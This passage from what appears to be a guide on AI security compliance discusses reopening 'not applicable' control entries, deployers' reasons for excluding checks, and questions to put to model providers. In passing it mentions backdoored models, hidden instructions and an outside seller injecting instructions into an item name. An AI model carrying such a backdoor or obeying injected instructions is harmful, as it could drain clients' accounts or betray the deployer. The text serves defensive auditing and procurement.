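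A company that doesn't yet have the probe can use almost the same entry. It would write "not implemented" beside hidden instructions and give a date for adding the probe, and the managing director would have to accept a larger risk until then.

#### What should reopen an entry

An entry describes a system as it was when the entry was written. The shop's "not applicable" entry depends on its assistant only looking up orders and writing text, so that reason would be gone if the shop let the assistant issue refunds. If the assistant began to refuse credit, the shop would have to give the people it refused reasons, although the security entry might not change. If the firm fine-tuned its agent again, the probe's measured error rates would no longer hold. A hosted model can change without any action by the shop, so the shop should repeat its attack tests when the provider announces a new version.

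Deployers are most likely to miss the arrival of better tools, because nothing in their own system changes. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends reviewing exceptions on a schedule as well as when the context changes, and a fixed review date serves the same purpose for a "not applicable" entry. It also has auditors check whether a company has defined what counts as a substantial change, such as a new AI feature, a connection to another company's software or a change in how customer data flows. The simplest way to act on this is to add the events that reopen the decision to the form engineers already use to request a change.

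### The reasons deployers give

"There is no threat it would treat" can be a sound reason, but that depends on how complete the threat list is. The shop's original list of likely attackers didn't include an outside seller who writes instructions into an item name. Before accepting the reason, an auditor should spend an hour trying to add a threat to the list.

A model being a black box does not make the control inapplicable, though deployers often treat it as if it did. Otherwise, a company could escape scrutiny by choosing the model it understood least. NIST treats technical infeasibility as a reason to find a compensating control, because the system still needs the protection. The introduction to ISO/IEC 42001 similarly notes that a lack of transparency or explainability can call for different safeguards. The shop also uses a black box, but its "not applicable" entry is sound because of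 what the assistant cannot do.

A deployer may reasonably decide that the methods aren't good enough. Published audits of hidden behaviour give good grounds for refusing to rely on a clean result, and a firm with a small budget would be right to spend it on payment limits first. But the threat remains, so the deployer should record a compensating control or an accepted risk, rather than mark the control as not applicable, and look at the methods again at the next review. The same applies to cost, which NIST accepts as grounds for using a compensating control.

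The lack of a legal requirement doesn't settle whether a firm needs the control to protect itself. OWASP warns that many rules concern harm to individuals and society and don't cover a company's own losses. Its example is the EU's AI Act, which doesn't address the protection of company secrets. A backdoor that emptied a client's bank account would be just as expensive whether or not the firm had a legal duty to look for it.

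"Our provider takes care of it" may well be true, in which case the entry is "supplier's responsibility" and the deployer needs evidence.

### Pressure on suppliers

The main objection to this approach is that it makes exclusion too easy. If thousands of companies mark inspection "not applicable", model providers will see little demand for it and may invest less in it. Companies may also tailor carelessly. In *Step 2 Specify Controls*, HITRUST argues that NIST's tailoring process is neither prescriptive nor managed, and that organisations often don't tailor their controls at all. HITRUST has a commercial interest in this criticism because it sells a competing framework, but columns of identical "N/A" entries make the criticism plausible.

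Requiring every deployer to claim the control wouldn't help much, though. The shop can't access its model's activations, so it could only produce documents, and perhaps attribution scores for a few sample replies. A provider can ignore those as easily as a "not applicable" entry. Asking the provider directly for evidence puts more pressure on it, especially before a customer signs or renews a contract. The Cloud Security Alliance tells companies that build on a model to ask the provider for evidence that it follows its own risk policies, and to run evaluations that don't depend on the provider.

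The objection is still partly valid, because a small shop has little influence over a large AI company. OWASP observes that providers are typically not very open about their security measures, which makes it hard to get enough assurance, and hopes that regulation will improve this. Shared questionnaires may help in the meantime. Virtualization Review describes a 320-question one that accompanies the AI Controls Matrix, and deployers can use it to evaluate suppliers. A provider that has answered it for a bank can send the same answers to a small shop.

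A deployer of a hosted model should ask its provider for:

- the exact version of the model behind the service, and notice before it changes
- the latest independent assessment, with who carried it out, who paid and whether it included attacks on the model
- the scope of any security certificate or audit report, and whether it covers risks specific to AI
- the provider's Statement of Applicability, if it has a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001 or 42001
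- results of prompt injection tests on that version, including the number of attempts
- any inspection of the model's internals, with the detection rate on planted behaviours and the number of false alarms
- where the model runs, what the provider logs, how long it keeps conversations and whether it trains on them.

Some of these requests are ordinary. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* already recommends annual assessments by qualified people who are independent of the developers, with adversarial testing where applicable. ISO/IEC 42001 requires companies that follow it to make their necessary controls available to interested parties, "as appropriate", and a paying customer can reasonably claim to be one.

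A provider is most likely to refuse the request about internals. The shop can manage without that answer because its safety doesn't depend on the model behaving well. A deployer that has written "supplier's responsibility" beside inspection needs the answer, and if the provider refuses, the deployer has to change the entry to a compensating control or an accepted risk.
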